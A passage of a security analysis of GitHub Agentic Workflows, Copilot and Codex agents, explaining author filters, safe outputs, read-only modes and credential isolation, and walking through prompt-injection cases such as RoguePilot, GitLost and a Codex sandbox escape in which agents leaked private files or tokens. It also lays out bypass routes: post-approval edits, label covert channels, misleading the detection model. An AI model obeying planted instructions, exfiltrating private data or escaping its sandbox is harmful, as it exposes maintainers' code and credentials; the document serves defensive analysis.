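The check takes place in a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. One component, which GitHub calls a guard, uses GitHub's rules to attach a set of tags to each issue or comment. A second, simpler component passes an item on only if it has every tag that the agent's floor requires. Because the second component only compares tags, GitHub can add a guard for another service, such as Jira, without changing it. The gateway doesn't notify the agent when it removes an item, but it logs each one, so a maintainer can find out later what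 was missing.

An `approved` floor admits text from more people than lockdown mode does. An organisation member may have only the read role in `app`, and an invited collaborator may have only the triage role. In the attack that Jha described, a collaborator with the triage role got a late comment into a run. An `approved` floor would let that comment through, but lockdown mode would exclude it because the collaborator lacks push access.

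The lack of a default floor on private repositories matters when a workflow there also reads public ones. An agent that runs in the private `billing` repository and checks the public `app` repository for related bug reports will receive strangers' issues unless the operator sets a floor. If the agent can also post in `app`, instructions in one of those issues could lead it to publish private data from `billing` there.

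In the first days, public-repository workflows that signed in through a GitHub App had no automatic floor, a problem that version 0.62.5 fixed on 21 March, according to GitHub's next *Weekly Update* (2026).

### How maintainers can override a level

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of particular authors and items. The gateway applies the overrides in this order:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the agent never receives the item, whatever else applies.
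2. If the item has a refusal label, its level drops to `none`.
3. If a qualified maintainer has added a disapproving reaction, such as a thumbs-down, the level also drops to `none` by default.
4. If the author is a trusted user or bot, or the item has an approval label or an approving reaction, the level rises to `approved`. Something already at `merged` stays there.
5. If none of these applies, the item keeps its original level.

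Reactions count only if the operator turns that feature on. By default, the person reacting must be at the `approved` level too.

For example, the maintainers of `app` might keep the default floor and choose `human-reviewed` as an approval label and `needs-security-review` as a refusal label. Someone with no connection to the project then reports a crash.

| What happens to the issue | Level | Can the agent read it? |
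|---|---|---|
| The stranger files it | `none` | No |
| A maintainer reads it and adds `human-reviewed` | `approved` | Yes |
| The stranger edits the description | `approved` | Yes |
| Another maintainer adds `needs-security-review` | `none` | No |
| The maintainers block the stranger's account | `blocked` | No |

The third row is the dangerous one because people can edit their own issues. GitHub's rules calculate a level from the author and the labels, without checking whether the issue changed after somebody added a label. A stranger could file an honest bug report, wait for the label and then add an injection. Claude Code Action has a cut-off for late edits, but GitHub doesn't describe one. A team that uses approval labels could use a small script to remove the label whenever the issue changes.

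A label applies to the whole issue, so comments on it from other strangers should keep their own trust level. A maintainer can let the agent read one of those comments by approving it with a reaction.

Teams also need to check who can add the approval label. GitHub sets a minimum level for people whose reactions count but describes no such minimum for people who add labels. Anyone with the triage role can add a label, and so can an agent if its workflow allows it. One of GitHub Next's examples uses `triaged` as an approval label. If a triage agent also adds `triaged` to the issues it has sorted, a stranger could get that agent to approve an injection meant for a second agent with access to `billing`. No agent should be able to apply the approval label.

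### Text that arrives with the triggering event

The gateway filters the results of tool calls. But a workflow's author can also insert the text of the triggering issue or comment directly into the prompt, so the model receives it before calling any tool.

After the triggering account passes the role check, a job cleans the title and body, a step GitHub calls "content sanitization", and the workflow can then use the cleaned text in its prompt. GitHub (2025) told workflow authors to use this version because the raw text could notify people by name or set off other bots. Cleaning makes the text less likely to trigger GitHub's own features, but a plain-English request to copy a file from `billing` would probably remain.

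Neither step, as GitHub describes them, checks the text's author against the workflow's floor. This matters when a maintainer starts a run on a stranger's issue, for example by adding a label. The maintainer passes the role check. If the agent tried to fetch the issue with a tool, the gateway would withhold it, but the prompt may already contain the stranger's description.

The reference page for the filter says it works on tool calls during the run, while GitHub's guide to automated maintenance says it removes untrusted authors' content before the run starts. An incident in GitHub's own repository fits the reference page better. In the week when integrity levels replaced lockdown, a triage agent started on a new issue, tried three times to read it and got empty results each time. The run had clearly begun, and the prompt evidently didn't include enough of the issue for the agent to work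 from. The agent reported missing data instead of guessing a label.

Operators who want the floor to apply to the triggering issue can leave the event's text out of the prompt, as that workflow apparently did. The agent then has to fetch the issue through the gateway.

### Copilot's rule on comments

GitHub says Copilot cloud agent responds only to comments from people with write access to the repository, and Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says it ignores other people's comments. Copilot's automations start without anyone asking. According to GitHub, by default they also ignore events from people without write access.

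This rule keeps a stranger from giving Copilot an order in a comment. It is less certain that the rule also keeps Copilot from reading strangers' comments, since Copilot could read a comment without responding to it. When a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot, it still receives the issue's description. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, Copilot filters out hidden characters, but an instruction in visible text would remain.

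Copilot code review is exposed in a similar way. Its prompt can include a pull request's title and body, and outside contributors write both for the pull requests they open.

### Outsiders' words under a trusted name

All these filters check which account posted a text, but someone else may have written it. When a maintainer quotes a stranger's comment in a reply, the reply is a new comment at the `approved` level, so the quoted words pass the filter even if the gateway still withholds the original. People often quote each other in long threads, usually without thinking about which agent will read the result.

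Bots also copy outside text past the filter, on a larger scale. GitHub counts Dependabot as a trusted bot, so the release notes it copies from other projects pass the filter.

An agent can also pass on a stranger's text. Suppose a triage agent in `app` has a low floor, reads a stranger's issue and posts a summary through `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The summary appears under the name of the GitHub Actions bot, which GitHub places at the `approved` level. If the triage agent copied an injection into its summary, a second agent with an `approved` floor would receive it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* identifies this kind of danger in shared caches, where an agent that has read untrusted material saves data for a more trusted one, and comments can carry data between agents in much the same way.

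GitHub Next recommends the highest level, a `merged` floor, for agents that review or restructure code, because a maintainer has accepted everything those agents see. But a maintainer who merges a pull request has usually checked whether the code works, and may not have looked for text addressed to an AI agent in a test file or a long description. Merging raises that text to the highest level, whoever wrote it. A `merged` floor also hides ordinary issues, including the maintainers' own, so it suits few jobs beyond work on the code itself.

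If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat the attacker's comments as approved, as GitHub Next acknowledges. Once the maintainers notice, they can add the account to the blocked list, and GitHub lets an organisation keep one such list for all its workflows. However, a workflow can run setup steps before the agent starts, and the proxy that filters what those steps fetch with the `gh` command applies the floor but not the blocked list. A setup step could therefore still fetch the attacker's comments at the `approved` level and save them in a file that the agent reads.

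### Why triage workflows lower the floor

An agent can't sort new bug reports if it never receives them. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (March 2026) counted 1,543 items removed by filtering in 52 workflow runs over seven days in the repository where GitHub develops Agentic Workflows. Of these, 1,132 came from the tool that lists issues, and an automatic triage workflow was one of the two workflows that lost the most items.

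The number overstates how many issues went unread, because the gateway logs an issue again each time a search finds it. According to a later report in the same series, from 1 April 2026, several scheduled workflows kept finding the same community issues and failing to read them. The report predicted that the count would grow daily unless somebody intervened.

The obvious remedy is to lower the floor. GitHub recommends `unapproved` for triage and sets its example, Repo Assist, to that level. The guide describes Repo Assist as seeing everything people submit, including submissions from untrusted users. But according to GitHub's table of levels, `unapproved` excludes people with no connection to the project, including many who report bugs. One of the issues in Classmethod's test came from such a person. To fetch every report through its tools, the agent needs a floor of `none`, which lets in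 text from anyone the maintainers haven't blocked.

GitHub argues that a low floor is acceptable for a triage agent because the agent can do little harm if its workflow permits only a few kinds of write, such as adding a label or posting a comment. But a single comment can publish the contents of a file, so a low floor, like an open trigger gate, is safe on the cross-repository path only when the agent can't read anything private.

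### Other ways in

The author filter is meant to empty U, the set of places where the agent reads outsiders' text. It closes the path only if it covers every one of those places. In the running example, a filter that removes outsiders' issues and pull requests but misses their comments leaves 6 of the 18 routes open.

Even within GitHub, complete coverage is difficult. A single request to GitHub's GraphQL interface can return an issue with its comments nested inside. When GitHub introduced the proxy for `gh` in March 2026, it filtered such responses at the top level, but whether it filtered the nested items depended on the guard, according to GitHub (2026). A maintainer's issue could therefore pass the filter with strangers' comments still attached. GitHub reported that a later release of the gateway closed five gaps in the guard's coverage of GitHub's tools. Each such gap can let an outsider's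 text reach the agent until somebody finds it.

An agent may also read text from outside GitHub, such as a web page linked from a maintainer's issue or the documentation of a package it has just installed. GitHub's guard can't filter this text by author, but the operator can block most web access or remove the tools the agent uses to read it.

GitHub Next says integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories, because the system tracks where private data came from but doesn't yet control where it goes. An agent that has read `billing` can still post in `app`, so one hostile sentence that gets past the filter may be enough to cause a leak.

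## Read-only tools and restricted writing

Even if a stranger's instruction gets past the author filter and the agent can read `billing`, a leak can still fail when W, the set of places where the agent can write and an outsider can read, is empty. People usually call such an agent "read-only", but they use the term for three different arrangements.

A maintainer can create a fine-grained token that grants read access to code and issues but no write access. GitHub's API then rejects any write made with that token, whichever program sends it. GitHub's MCP server does not hide tools when the token is fine-grained, so the agent can still try to post a comment, but the attempt fails.

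An operator can also start GitHub's MCP server with the `--read-only` flag, which makes the server offer only tools that read. The token may still have permission to write, so this limit depends on the server and covers only calls that go through it.

In the third arrangement, the agent has read-only access but can propose writes, which a separate job checks and carries out. The workflow as a whole can therefore still write. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this design.

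| What is "read-only" | What enforces the limit | What could still write to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| The token | GitHub's API | Another credential in the session |
| The MCP server | The server, by leaving out write tools | Another program using the same token, or another credential |
| The agent's part of a workflow | GitHub's API, through the permissions of the agent's job | The separate job, using text the agent composed |

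### Choosing the server's tools

Operators can also choose which tools the MCP server offers. The `--toolsets` setting selects groups of related tools, such as those for issues, and `--tools` selects individual tools. On the hosted server, an `X-MCP-Tools` header can also select individual tools.

GitHub presented selecting tools individually mainly as a way to save space in the model's context window. Someone who needs one tool for reading files and another for reading pull requests would otherwise load two toolsets containing 27 tools in total. GitHub found that loading only three to ten popular tools used about 60–90% less context than loading the default toolsets.

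Limiting an agent to a few tools can still be dangerous, because the `--tools` setting restricts which tools it can call but not which repositories it can use them on. The GitHub README illustrates the setting with `get_file_contents`, `issue_read` and `create_pull_request`. With these three tools, an agent can read a stranger's issue in `app`, read a file in `billing` and publish the file's contents in the description of a pull request in `app`, provided `app` has a branch the agent can open the request from.

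The two settings also add to each other. An operator who enables the `repos` toolset and then lists `issue_read` gets `issue_read` plus everything in `repos`, including its write tools. Read-only mode overrides both settings, so the server leaves out a write tool even if the operator lists it by name.

### What read-only mode leaves open

Suppose the maintainer starts the server in read-only mode with the classic token that allowed 72 routes earlier. The agent reads the planted issue in `app`, follows its instructions and opens a private file in `billing`. It then tries to comment on `app` but has no tool for doing so. The server now offers none of the 72 routes, but the agent has still read the private file.

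The file's contents can still get out in other ways:

- **Web requests.** An agent with a browser tool can request a page on the attacker's site and put the stolen text in the address.
- **Other MCP servers.** GitHub's read-only flag has no effect on a second server that can post to a chat service or a public website.
- **The command line.** The agent may be able to post through `gh` under a separate login.
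- **The reply.** An image or link in the agent's answer can carry data to an outside server, as in the leak Legit Security found in GitLab Duo. The maintainer might also ask for a draft answer to the bug report and paste it into `app` without noticing that it quotes `billing`.

Read-only mode therefore prevents leaks only if the operator also addresses these other ways for data to get out. An operator can remove tools and stop the application from loading external images, but can't stop a person from pasting the agent's reply somewhere public.

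### Limits on web requests

Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a container and sends its web traffic through a proxy that forwards requests only to permitted domains. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says this is meant to prevent data theft. If the attacker's domain isn't permitted, the proxy blocks any request to it, regardless of content.

Copilot cloud agent also has a firewall. In July 2025, GitHub introduced settings that let repository administrators add permitted hosts, drop GitHub's recommended list for a stricter set-up, or turn the firewall off (*Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent*, 2025). GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that organisation administrators could make these choices for every repository and stop repository administrators from adding hosts. By default, repository administrators still choose the settings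 for their own repositories.

A list of allowed domains limits where an agent can send requests, but not what the requests contain. If the list includes a package registry that accepts uploads, an attacker could put their own registry login in the injection and tell the agent to publish the stolen file there as a package, without needing any of the maintainer's credentials. Shorter lists reduce this risk, but coding agents often need registries to install the software they work on.

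The firewall also has no effect on writes the workflow permits. In Agentic Workflows, a separate job posts the agent's comment on GitHub after the agent finishes.

### How safe outputs work

A safe output is a kind of write that the workflow's author declares in advance, such as adding a comment or opening a pull request. GitHub Next distinguishes safe outputs, which limit what an agent can export, from integrity filtering, which limits what it can view. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* and *Security Architecture* together describe the following sequence.

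1. The agent starts in a job with read-only permissions. It reads the issue and any other material it can access.
2. To propose a comment, it calls a tool named `add_comment`. The tool records the text in a file and returns an identifier, but posts nothing.
3. The agent exits.
4. A detection job, which can't write to GitHub either, gives the proposal to another AI model to examine. If the model reports a threat, the workflow stops.
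5. A job with permission to write checks the proposal against the workflow's settings and posts the comment.

The agent never has write permission, so a prompt injection can't make it skip the checks. The settings can limit several properties of a write.

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Kind of write | Only the kinds the workflow allows |
| Number | By default, one comment, one new issue and one new pull request per run for workflows that allow them |
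| Item | By default, a comment goes on the issue or pull request that started the run; `"*"` allows any |
| Repository | A fixed repository, a list, or `"*"` for whichever repository the agent names |
| Links and mentions | Web addresses on unlisted domains become "(redacted)"; a comment may contain up to 50 links by default; most mentions of people outside the project don't notify them |
| Size | Up to 65,000 characters in a new issue's text; by default, up to 4,096 KB in a code change |

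The job also restricts changes to sensitive files, such as workflow files and lists of dependencies. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says in one place that such a change makes the write fail by default, and in another that GitHub opens the pull request and asks for a human review. Operators who need one of these behaviors should set it explicitly.

These checks work well against spam and sabotage. An agent that tries to open 200 issues can open only one, and an agent allowed only to comment can't merge code.

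### One comment is enough

Suppose a workflow in `app` investigates bug reports, and the maintainer has given its GitHub tools a token that can read `billing` and `keys`. Its only safe output is one comment on the issue that started the run. This reduces W from three kinds of place to one, so the number of routes falls from 18 to 6.

A stranger opens an issue asking the agent to include a pricing file from `billing` in its answer. A maintainer starts the run, and the stranger's text reaches the agent because the author filter is set low. The agent reads the file and proposes a comment that contains it. The workflow allows comments, and the agent has proposed only one, on the correct issue, with no links, mentions or passwords. Unless the detection model flags the comment, the write job publishes the file. Levi's *GitLost* reported a leak through a public comment in this system.

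Another copy of GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, apparently an older one, lists "defense against prompt injection" among the benefits. The newer page omits this from the same passage and warns that outputs may publish content automatically. The newer wording is more accurate because safe outputs limit what an agent can do after a prompt injection but don't prevent the injection itself.

A new issue can carry even more than a comment because, by default, the agent can attach up to ten text files of up to 1 MB each. It can also attach a file by giving its path, without reading the file into its conversation. A separate program reads the file and rejects paths to common locations for credentials, but it accepts ordinary files in the workspace. If the workflow has copied `billing` there, the agent could publish ten source files without opening any of them.

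If the operator leaves out the `safe-outputs` section, GitHub still lets the agent create one issue per run, and anyone could read an issue created in `app`. The operator has to set `create-issue: false` to remove this tool.

### Safer places and forms for the output

An operator can do better by sending the output somewhere private. If the workflow's only safe output is a new issue in `billing`, the agent can read strangers' reports and private code without outsiders seeing its conclusions. A maintainer then decides what to post in `app`.

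If the workflow runs in `app`, some of the agent's text may still become public. By default, GitHub reports a failed run as an issue in the workflow's own repository. The issue can include a short reason written by the agent, after GitHub removes any secrets it recognises. The operator can turn off these issues or send them to another repository, but the reason can still appear in the run's summary, which outsiders can read in a public repository. Running the workflow in `billing` on a schedule avoids this, because outsiders can't see that repository's issues or runs.

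The same problem affects staged mode, a setting for trying out a workflow without making changes. GitHub puts a preview of each proposed write in the run's summary. In a public repository, that preview may make the text public before the operator has inspected it.

GitHub's environment protection rules can also require a person's approval before the write job runs. The reviewer could notice that a comment contains `billing` code and reject it. But GitHub Actions stores the proposal as a file attached to the run, and people who can read a repository can generally download such files. In `app`, an outsider may therefore be able to download the text before anyone reviews it.

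Limiting the agent to labels from a fixed list greatly reduces how much stolen text it can leak, but some can still get out. Eight permitted labels give 256 possible combinations, enough to convey one character per run. Leaking a 10,000-character file would take 10,000 runs, but a short password would take far fewer. GitHub's security model does not cover such covert channels.

The label list needs to contain exact names. If it contains a pattern such as `team-*` and the operator lets the agent create missing labels, the agent can put words from `billing` in a new label's name. GitHub disables label creation by default.

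### What content screening recognises

Push protection in GitHub's MCP server, introduced in August 2025, blocks tool calls in which it detects credentials. It first covered public repositories on the hosted server. According to GitHub, it now also covers private repositories that have GitHub Advanced Security, a paid set of security features. It is on by default for these repositories, even if their own push protection is off.

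Suppose a file in `billing` contains a key for a payment service and the company's formula for setting discounts. If the agent tries to post the file in `app` and the scanner recognises the key, the server blocks the call. The agent can remove the key and try again, as GitHub advises users to do after a block. The server then accepts the file with the discount formula still in it, because the formula looks like any other code.

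GitHub returns an explanation the agent can use and, in some cases, a link that lets a user bypass the block. A bypass is useful when the "key" is a harmless example in documentation, but a prompt-injected agent might persuade a hurried user that a real key is harmless.

By default, the model in the Agentic Workflows detection job checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. It might detect that a pricing file doesn't belong in an answer to a bug report, but none of the three categories covers private text as such. The model is also given only the proposed output and the workflow's context, not the live repositories, so it can't compare the comment with what is in `billing`.

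An operator can give the detection model extra instructions or run other scanners alongside it. A rule that looks for the name of an internal server is fairly easy to write, but recognising any passage from a private codebase is much harder. The detection model also reads text that the attacker has influenced, so the attacker may be able to mislead it too.

If the detection job itself fails, GitHub stops the write. After a warning, GitHub still opens the pull request but asks for changes before anybody merges it. This request can keep bad code out of the project, but any private text in the pull request is already public.

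### Copilot's branch limits

Copilot cloud agent has a similar problem. When GitHub launched the agent, TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* reported that by default it could push only to a branch, a separate line of changes that a project can review before adding it to the main code. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says that Copilot makes changes on a branch, prepares them for review and doesn't finalise them on its own.

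Agentic Workflows also limits which branches a pull request can target. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the workflow's author sets the target branch in advance, and the agent can choose another only if it matches a permitted pattern.

These limits protect the main code from an agent's mistakes or sabotage, but they don't keep a branch secret. In `app`, outsiders can read every branch as soon as the agent pushes to it. If Copilot has a token for `billing` and copies private code from there into its `app` branch, rejecting the pull request won't make that code private again.

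### When the limit is only an instruction

Workflow authors also write limits into the agent's instructions. In Agentic Workflows, these instructions are in the same file as the settings that control permissions, tools and outputs, with the settings at the top and the instructions below.

In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) studied 1,248 of these files from 276 repositories. They drew a random sample of 294, left out six they couldn't label, and sorted the instructions in the other 288 by purpose.

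| Type of instruction | Files out of 288 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted files or actions | 221 | 76.7% |
| Any safety instruction | 72 | 25.0% |
| Limits on execution, such as read-only commands or no web requests | 40 | 13.9% |
| Defence against prompt injection | 27 | 9.4% |
| Protection of confidential information | 21 | 7.3% |

The share for prompt injection applies to the 288 labelled files, and the share among all 1,248 is probably between about 6% and 12%, allowing for sampling error. The researchers included only repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so small private experiments may differ.

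The other 90.6% of workflows may still have some protection, because the researchers labelled only the instructions and ignored the settings. A file that never mentions injection may still have a strict author filter and no public output. Workflows that do include a warning aren't necessarily safe either. One workflow in the sample, from Microsoft's Azure project, instructs the agent to treat issues and comments as untrusted. That may help, but the model can still follow instructions that a stranger writes in them.

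A workflow from the ASP.NET Core project limits comments in both its instructions, which tell the agent to "post at most one comment", and its settings, which include `max: 1`. If an injection causes the agent to ignore the instruction and propose twenty comments, the write job still won't post more than one. Khelifi and colleagues recommend using settings for firm limits and instructions for judgements that depend on the task.

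Keeping the settings and instructions consistent takes continuing work. In the median project, 74.5% of later changes to these files touched the settings and 50.0% touched the instructions, with some touching both. Of the 365 projects in the initial collection, 108 took at least one workflow's source from another repository. If that source later gains a new output, a project that updates its copy may give its agent a new way to publish.

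Some instructions have no matching setting. A maintainer can tell the agent never to quote private code in a public comment, but the safe-output settings can't enforce that rule, because the write job can't determine which repository the text came from. The maintainer can enforce it only indirectly, by removing the agent's access to private code or its permission to publish free text.

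## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The limits on repositories, tools and writing work only if the agent can't use any credential except the one its operator gave it. A token for `app` alone, for example, won't keep an agent out of `billing` if the agent can get a broader token. An agent with a command line can run programs and open files, and the machine it runs on often holds credentials meant for something else.

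GitHub lists places where a prompt-injected agent could find credentials, including configuration files, SSH keys (files that log a user in without a password), workflow logs and the operating system's records of running programs. Suppose the maintainer gives the agent a fine-grained token for `app`, but a release script on the same machine uses the maintainer's classic token. If the agent finds the classic token, it can read all eight private repositories.

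The agent could also send the token to the attacker, who could then call GitHub's API from another computer, where most of the earlier limits have no effect.

| Limit | What enforces it | Does it bind an attacker who has the token? |
|---|---|---|
| The token's repositories, permissions and expiry | GitHub's API | Yes |
| A repository lock, author filter or read-only mode | A gateway or MCP server | No |
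| Safe outputs | A separate job in the workflow | No, though a token without write permission still can't write |

Once the attacker has the token, they can download the `billing` repository directly, so they don't need a public place to collect its contents either.

### An agent in an ordinary Actions job

A GitHub Actions job runs its steps on one virtual machine. According to GitHub, everything in the job shares a single trust domain by default, and tokens and keys are stored in environment variables and files that every process on the machine can see. This arrangement suits build scripts, which do the same thing each time, but is much less suitable for an agent, because an issue filed by a stranger may influence which commands the agent runs.

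OpenAI's codex-action runs in a job of this kind, and OpenAI warns that Codex has "broad access" on GitHub's machines unless the user restricts it. By default, the action removes `sudo`, the command that gives a program administrator rights, before it starts Codex. OpenAI says this protects secrets in memory. A user can also run Codex under a separate account with fewer rights. On Windows, the action works only with the safety strategy set to `unsafe`.

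The `read-only` strategy stops Codex from changing files or using the network, but Codex still runs with elevated privileges. OpenAI tells users not to rely on this strategy alone to protect secrets.

In OpenAI's example workflow, Codex reviews a pull request in one job and a second job posts the review. This resembles safe outputs, but the first job also has permission to write to pull requests, which it doesn't appear to need. An agent that obtained the job's token could use that permission.

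### How Agentic Workflows separates the agent from the token

GitHub Agentic Workflows also runs on an Actions machine, so GitHub had to add the boundaries that machine lacks. It runs the agent in a container, which restricts the agent's access to files and the network, and keeps the credentials in other containers.

| Component | Credentials it holds | What GitHub trusts it to do |
|---|---|---|
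| Agent's container | None, by design | Nothing: GitHub assumes an attacker may control it |
| MCP gateway | Those for MCP servers, including the GitHub token | Start each MCP server in its own container and pass calls to it |
| API proxy | The key for the AI model | Forward the agent's requests to the model provider |
| Firewall | None | Set up the network connections and launch the agent's container |

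When the agent wants to read an issue in `app`, the request takes this route:

1. The agent calls a tool, and the firewall lets the call through to the gateway.
2. The gateway passes the call to GitHub's MCP server, which runs in a separate container with the token.
3. The server sends the request and the token to GitHub's API.
4. The text of the issue returns to the agent, while the token stays behind.

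The agent can therefore use the token and the model key without being able to read either. GitHub cautions that the API proxy doesn't separately check which code in the agent's container is calling it. A malicious program there couldn't copy the model key, but it could presumably run up the project's bill by sending requests through the proxy.

GitHub's design assumes that the machine's hardware, its container software and its kernel (the core of the operating system) work correctly. A flaw in any of them, or in the gateway or firewall, could undo the separation. A kernel flaw would be especially serious because the containers share the machine's kernel.

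Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that agents can now run in micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. To escape one, an agent would have to break a stronger boundary than that of a Docker container, the other choice. GitHub describes micro-VMs as a preview for compatible hosts.

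Coding agents also need compilers and other programs already installed on the runner. Reinstalling them inside the container would duplicate work and require the firewall to allow more domains. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to much of the runner's file system and hides the contents of selected folders by covering them with empty ones. But the runner's home and temporary directories remain writable, according to GitHub's architecture page. Programs often save logins in the home directory, so an operator should check what the setup steps leave there before the agent starts.

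Operators can weaken the separation. In its default strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects a workflow that gives the agent's job write permission. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a team adds its own job with a token for `billing`, it has to check for itself whether text or files from the agent can influence that job.

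### Codex and the tokens held by the runner

*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a flaw in the workflow that labelled new issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. Wang and colleagues had also reported that workflow's open trigger. Worty and Madder, of the security company Depi, write that a prompt injection led to control over the publication of OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month.

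*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) gives a more cautious account of what Depi proved. In Depi's own test environment, the agent escaped its sandbox and obtained two tokens from the runner, the program that carries out the job. One was the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Keeping both tokens out of the agent's own environment hadn't protected them.

The theft of the tokens is well supported, but Depi didn't fully establish that the whole attack would have worked against OpenAI's live set-up. Depi didn't publish a malicious release, and its test sandbox let Codex write to its working folder, while the one in OpenAI's public workflow was read-only. GitHub had also restricted one of the later steps in June 2026.

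The stolen `GITHUB_TOKEN` could reach only the Codex repository, which is public, so it gave no access to OpenAI's private code. The possible damage was still large because workflows in that repository publish software that other people install. Even when a token is limited to one repository, a thief can use it to send code to users if that repository publishes a popular package.

Antipov reports that OpenAI fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a direct request to a model that has no tools for running commands. The initial reward was $1,000, and a final decision is still pending. The replacement suits the job because a model that only returns text can't search the runner for tokens, though a stranger's issue may still produce a wrong label.

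An earlier Codex flaw exposed credentials that may have given much broader access. According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that attackers could steal users' GitHub OAuth tokens. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) warned of unauthorised access to internal codebases. OpenAI learned of the flaw on 16 December 2025, released a first patch within a week and added further protections by late January. TechRadar lists token controls among the changes.

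If such a token had the broad `repo` scope, a thief could use it to access `billing` directly, even if the user had chosen only `app` for the task. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's cloud version as running in isolated containers that protect the user's own machine and unrelated data. This isolation doesn't protect a GitHub token inside the container with the agent.

### RoguePilot and the reach of a codespace

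GitHub Codespaces gives a developer a cloud workspace with a copy of a repository and the Copilot assistant. In February 2026, Orca Security published an attack on it called RoguePilot. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot immediately received the issue's description as a prompt. Orca showed that a stranger's issue could lead Copilot to send the codespace's `GITHUB_TOKEN` to an outside server, which let the stranger take over the repository.

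The attack worked without the developer asking Copilot anything. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* reports that GitHub patched the flaw after Orca's warning. Orca advised vendors to stop automatically prompting agents with text from GitHub issues, and to give tokens narrower scope and shorter lifetimes.

The token in a codespace is also named `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but it can access more repositories than the one in an Actions job. GitHub normally limits it to the repository from which the user created the codespace, with write access if the user has it. But a project can use its `devcontainer.json` settings file to request access to other repositories. According to GitHub's *Managing access to other repositories within your codespace*, these must belong to the same user or organisation, and a wildcard can cover all of an organisation's repositories.

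The table shows what a thief could read if the maintainer in the running example opened a codespace on `app`, assuming that any extra permission includes reading code.

| Credentials in the codespace | Private repositories exposed |
|---|---|
| Default token | 0 |
| Token with added access to `acme/billing` | 1 |
| Token with added access to `acme/*` | 2 |
| Default token and the maintainer's own SSH key | Up to 8 |

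With the default token, the thief could change code in `app` but not read `billing`. In the second and third rows, the thief could again reach other repositories. The last row involves a credential that GitHub didn't put there. GitHub's *Troubleshooting authentication to a repository* recommends using the default token instead of SSH, which has no fine-grained repository permissions.

When a user creates a codespace, GitHub asks them to approve access to the extra repositories, and they can decline. An approval lasts until the requested permissions change, so a maintainer who approved access to `billing` months ago to make a build work would get the same access when opening a codespace from a stranger's issue today.

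GitHub is stricter about outsiders' code. If a user opens a codespace from a fork's pull request to a public repository, the token can access only the fork and open pull requests on the original, and GitHub withholds the user's codespace secrets. Its documentation describes no such limits for a codespace opened from an outsider's issue, which made sense when an issue was only something for the developer to read.

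### Secrets that Copilot never held

An agent can also expose credentials that were never in its own environment. In May 2025, days after GitHub released a preview of Copilot's coding agent, adnanthekhan found in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that an outsider could open an issue and, if a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, steal every Actions secret available to the repository, along with a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that had full write access. Assigning a feature request to Copilot is an ordinary thing for a maintainer to do.

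Copilot didn't need to read those secrets itself, because its changes could run in GitHub Actions with more access than the agent had. GitHub required a person with write access to approve workflow runs that Copilot started, but this requirement didn't cover runs that people started.

GitHub had been more careful with Dependabot. Workflows triggered by Dependabot's pull requests get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because the updates bring in outside code. For Copilot, GitHub kept the fuller access and relied on the approval.

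GitHub fixed one part of the problem within two days of the report and another in July 2025. On 2 December, adnanthekhan confirmed that a second flaw he had reported was still present and withheld its details.

With the `GITHUB_TOKEN` in this case, the thief could damage only the one repository. What the thief could do with the other secrets depended on what the maintainers had stored in `app`. A key for a testing service would let the thief misuse that service, but a token for `billing` that a maintainer had saved for some other workflow would let the thief read `billing`, even though Copilot's own token covered only `app`.

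### A narrow token beside a broad one

Isolating credentials doesn't by itself stop an agent from reading other repositories. If the gateway holds a token for `billing`, a prompt-injected agent can request files from `billing` through the gateway without stealing the token.

If the token covers only `app`, the gateway can't fetch those files, but the agent could still get them if it can reach a broader credential.

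The simplest way to meet that condition is to keep broader credentials off the machine, so that protecting them doesn't depend on a sandbox. If a job in `app` has only its `GITHUB_TOKEN` and a model key, even an agent that steals both can't read `billing`. Isolation becomes essential when the job needs another credential, or when an organisation runs agents on its own machines and also uses those machines for other projects.

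The check must also cover later jobs that use the agent's work. In the Cline attack, a shared cache connected the triage job to a release job with publishing credentials. If a release job in `app` holds a token for `billing` and runs files that the agent could have changed, code in those files can use the token to read `billing`, even after the agent's container has shut down.

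## When the controls were combined: GitLost and the tracking of private data

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines most of the controls described so far. A workflow can check who starts the agent, filter what it reads, keep its token in another container and let it write only through a separate job. In July 2026, Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, showed that the contents of a private file could still end up in a public comment. Noma named the attack GitLost.

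### What Noma tested

Noma used its own repositories, a public one called `poc` and a private one called `testlocal`. The workflow in `poc` started when somebody assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and could post one comment in reply. The agent could also read the other repositories, including the private one.

The researchers filed an issue in `poc` that looked like a routine message from a sales executive after a customer meeting. In it, they asked for the README of `testlocal`, among other questions. The workflow started once the issue had an assignee, and the agent fetched the README files of both repositories. The workflow then publicly posted the agent's answer, which included the private README.

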